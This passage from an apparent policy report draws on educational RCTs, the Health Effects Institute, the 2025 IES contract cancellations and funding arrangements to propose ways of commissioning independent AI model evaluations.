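Even when EEF's rules prevent bias, they can't guarantee that a trial's result will be useful. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 randomised trials with about 1.2 million pupils. EEF had commissioned 82 of them. The other 59 came from the evaluation centre of the US Institute of Education Sciences, which has similar rules on independence and publication.

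The programmes raised results by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. The 95 per cent confidence intervals averaged 0.30 standard deviations in width, so a typical trial with this result would be consistent with anything from slight harm to a large benefit.

To decide which trials were informative, the two researchers calculated a Bayes factor for each one. This is the probability of the trial's data if the programme works, divided by the probability of the same data if it doesn't. They counted a factor above 3 as evidence that the programme worked, one below a third as evidence that it didn't, and anything in between as uninformative.

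| Result | Share of the 141 trials |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the programme worked | 23% |
| Evidence that it didn't | 38% |
| Uninformative | 40% |

For EEF trials alone, the uninformative share was also 40 per cent, or about 33 trials. At EEF's usual price of around £500,000 each, those trials cost roughly £16 million.

Most of the trials were simply too small for the effects they were looking for. On average, a trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, and only a 23 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.06. To detect 0.06 as reliably as 0.21, a trial with the same design would need

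*(0.21 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 12*

times as many schools. A trial could therefore earn five padlocks and still be far too small to detect the average effect.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offer two other explanations. The earlier research behind the programmes may have been unreliable, or people may have turned sound research into poor programmes. The trials can't show which explanation matters most, and each needs a different remedy. If the programmes never worked, for example, larger trials would cost more and only confirm that.

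The estimated share of EEF trials that were uninformative has also changed. Lortie-Forgues put it at 55 per cent in a comment under a Schools Week article, but it is 40 per cent in the published paper. According to the paper, a colleague spotted a software problem in an earlier version, which may explain the difference.

There are reasonable replies to the criticism. The 38 per cent of trials that found evidence against a programme were useful, because schools could stop paying for those programmes. Matthew Kraft, an education economist at Brown University, argued in 2020 that researchers should treat effects between 0.05 and 0.20 as medium, since a cheap programme with a small effect can still be worth buying. But his argument makes the trials' small size a bigger problem, because the effects they were likely to miss were worth finding.

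Small trials also mislead when they succeed, because a small trial usually needs some luck to produce an impressive result. Sam Sims and Jake Anders, working with Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, later studied 22 trials with promising results and estimated that they exaggerated the effects by 52 per cent or more on average.

If a buyer of human uplift studies expects an AI model to raise amateurs' success rate by 5 percentage points, it should likewise check before signing the contract whether the planned number of participants is large enough to detect that increase. If not, it should pay for one larger study instead of three small ones.

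### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and engine makers set it up because each side distrusted research the other had paid for. They have traditionally split its core budget equally.

The institute puts several barriers between these funders and its researchers. The funders can suggest topics, but they can't pick a researcher or stop a report. The institute's directors don't represent either side. A committee of scientists chooses the studies, mostly through open competitions, and follows the work. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, reviews each final report and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with it. The institute also publishes studies that find no effect, and it doesn't recommend regulations.

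The Health Effects Institute's best-known work is a reanalysis of another group's study. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities, followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this result for its 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused and asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

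The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and Harvard gave the team access to the records. The team compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. It found a few errors, but its figure for the difference in death rates, 28 per cent, was almost the same as Harvard's. The link between pollution and deaths remained when the team tried other statistical methods and other possible explanations, although it was stronger among people with less education. The institute published the reanalysis in 2000, with a similar check of a larger American Cancer Society study.

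A reanalysis can't fix a study's design, and the Harvard study still covered only six cities. But both sides could now debate what the result meant without accusing Harvard of hiding its data.

The institute has also had to correct research it funded. In 2002, scientists on its study of 90 American cities discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had distorted the results. They had estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.41 per cent for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. The corrected figure was 0.27 per cent, or 0.21 with a different method. The institute published the new analyses the following year, although the smaller estimates were less convenient for EPA, which provided half of the institute's funding.

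The Health Effects Institute's procedures prevent its funders from changing a finding, but its funding is less secure. EPA's half depends on a budget that Congress votes on every year, and vehicle makers contribute voluntarily. Either funder could badly damage the institute by withdrawing its money.

### The cancellations of February 2025

The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Education Department, also had good rules on independence. On 10 February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, announced it had ended 89 of the institute's contracts, which it valued at $881 million. Three days later the Education Department cancelled another $336 million in contracts for ten regional laboratories, which helped states and school districts use research.

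These sums are the full values of the contracts, including money the government had already spent, so the savings were much smaller. The cancellations stopped long-running surveys of pupils and work on the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews the evidence on teaching methods. They also ended trials already running in schools, including one that offered teenagers with disabilities extra help to prepare for work or college. The department kept the main national tests of pupils' progress. In March it dismissed most of the institute's staff, leaving few people who could have managed the cancelled contracts.

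Research associations sued in April, arguing that federal law required much of the cancelled work. In June a federal judge in Washington refused to order the department to restore the work while two of the cases continued. That month the department told the court it had restarted, or planned to restart, about 20 of roughly 100 cancelled contracts.

Restarting a study can't always recover the lost data. If a survey follows the same children every year and misses a year, nobody can later test them at the age they were that year.

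### Termination for convenience

The government didn't have to show that the researchers had done anything wrong. Most American federal contracts contain a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end the contract whenever this is in its interest. The contractor gets paid for the work it has done, with a reasonable profit on that work, and for the cost of closing the project, but it doesn't get the profit it expected on the remaining work. A contractor can challenge the decision if officials acted in bad faith, but bad faith is very hard to prove.

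If the government cancels a $10 million contract for a five-year trial after the evaluator has done $6 million of work, it saves at most $4 million, minus the cost of closing the trial. But if the pupils were due to take the main test in the fifth year, the government has paid $6 million for a trial without a result.

British buyers usually have a similar right. Standard central government terms let a department end a call-off without giving a reason, commonly with 90 days' notice, and the notice period for an Alignment Project grant is shorter. Such a clause is sensible because a buyer shouldn't have to keep paying for a test that nobody needs any more, but it becomes dangerous when the people who can use it dislike the results.

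A multi-year contract protects an evaluator less than it appears to if the buyer can cancel with three months' notice. It still helps the evaluator hire people, because the evaluator doesn't have to request a new budget every spring. An evaluator that wants more protection should negotiate a longer notice period, payment for finishing any tests it has started, and the right to keep and publish completed results if the buyer cancels. The buyer can grant the right to publish at no cost, and doing so removes one reason to cancel, since ending the contract would no longer suppress the findings.

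An endowment gives more protection from political pressure because the government has already handed over the money. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) began in 2011 with £125 million from the Department for Education, and the government added £137 million in 2022. A minister who dislikes one of EEF's reports can refuse to top up the fund again, but can't easily take back the money EEF already has. The evaluators are less secure, since EEF can still end their grants.

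This protection is expensive. A fund of £100 million that earns 4 per cent a year after inflation can spend £4 million a year permanently, or about £9 million a year if it spends everything over 15 years. That would be plenty to pay outside evaluators, but the government would have to set aside £1.5 billion to provide AISI's whole £60 million a year permanently.

An endowment also makes it harder to get rid of a bad fund. If EEF's staff had ignored the criticism of their trials, the government would have had to wait until the fund needed more money.

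### Which designs suit AI evaluation

| | Who assigns the work | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE's assessment groups | NIHR, for NICE | NIHR | NICE, and a journal for long reports | NIHR |
| Education Endowment Foundation | EEF, after a competition within its panel | EEF, from its endowment | EEF | EEF |
| Health Effects Institute | A committee of scientists | EPA and vehicle makers | The institute, with a separate committee's commentary | The institute can end a study, and either funder can stop paying |
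| Institute of Education Sciences | The institute, usually after a competition | Congress, through the Education Department | The institute | The government, at any time |

None of these arrangements lets the company or developer with the most to gain choose its own evaluator. The arrangements differ much more in how quickly they can start work and how easily a government can stop them.

NICE's approach suits routine tests of new AI models, because the buyer can reserve staff before it knows which model they will test. AISI could buy 16 units a year from each of three groups, with a unit defined as, for example, one two-week test with a report. The groups would need some spare capacity, because a contract based on average demand won't help much if three developers release models in the same month. The buyer should also set a date after which the developer can submit new evidence or a new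 version of the model only if it pays for more of the group's time and the deadline is moved. Otherwise the evaluators will have the same problem as Warwick, with even less time to deal with it.

A standing panel makes sense only if there is enough work to keep it busy. A government that tests two models a year would do better to join another country's scheme or share a panel with that country.

EEF's panel is a better template for large studies with human participants. These studies already take months, so a two-stage competition and a published protocol add little delay. The buyer could also copy EEF's padlock ratings, scoring each evaluation on its sample size, access to the model and elicitation effort. It should report separately whether the margin of error was small enough to answer the original question, because EEF's ratings can be high even when the margin is too large.

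The Health Effects Institute offers the most useful precedent for disputes about secret tests. If a developer claims that a government's test is faulty, an independent team could examine the tasks and rerun the scoring without publishing either, as Krewski's team did with Harvard's records. Both sides would have to accept the team before they know what it will find.

A jointly funded institute could also commission research on evaluation methods, provided that several developers contribute according to a fixed formula and none has a seat on its committees. The government would need to match their contributions to keep the institute from depending on the industry. With enough reserves to cover two years of spending, the institute could finish its current studies if the largest developer or the government stopped contributing.
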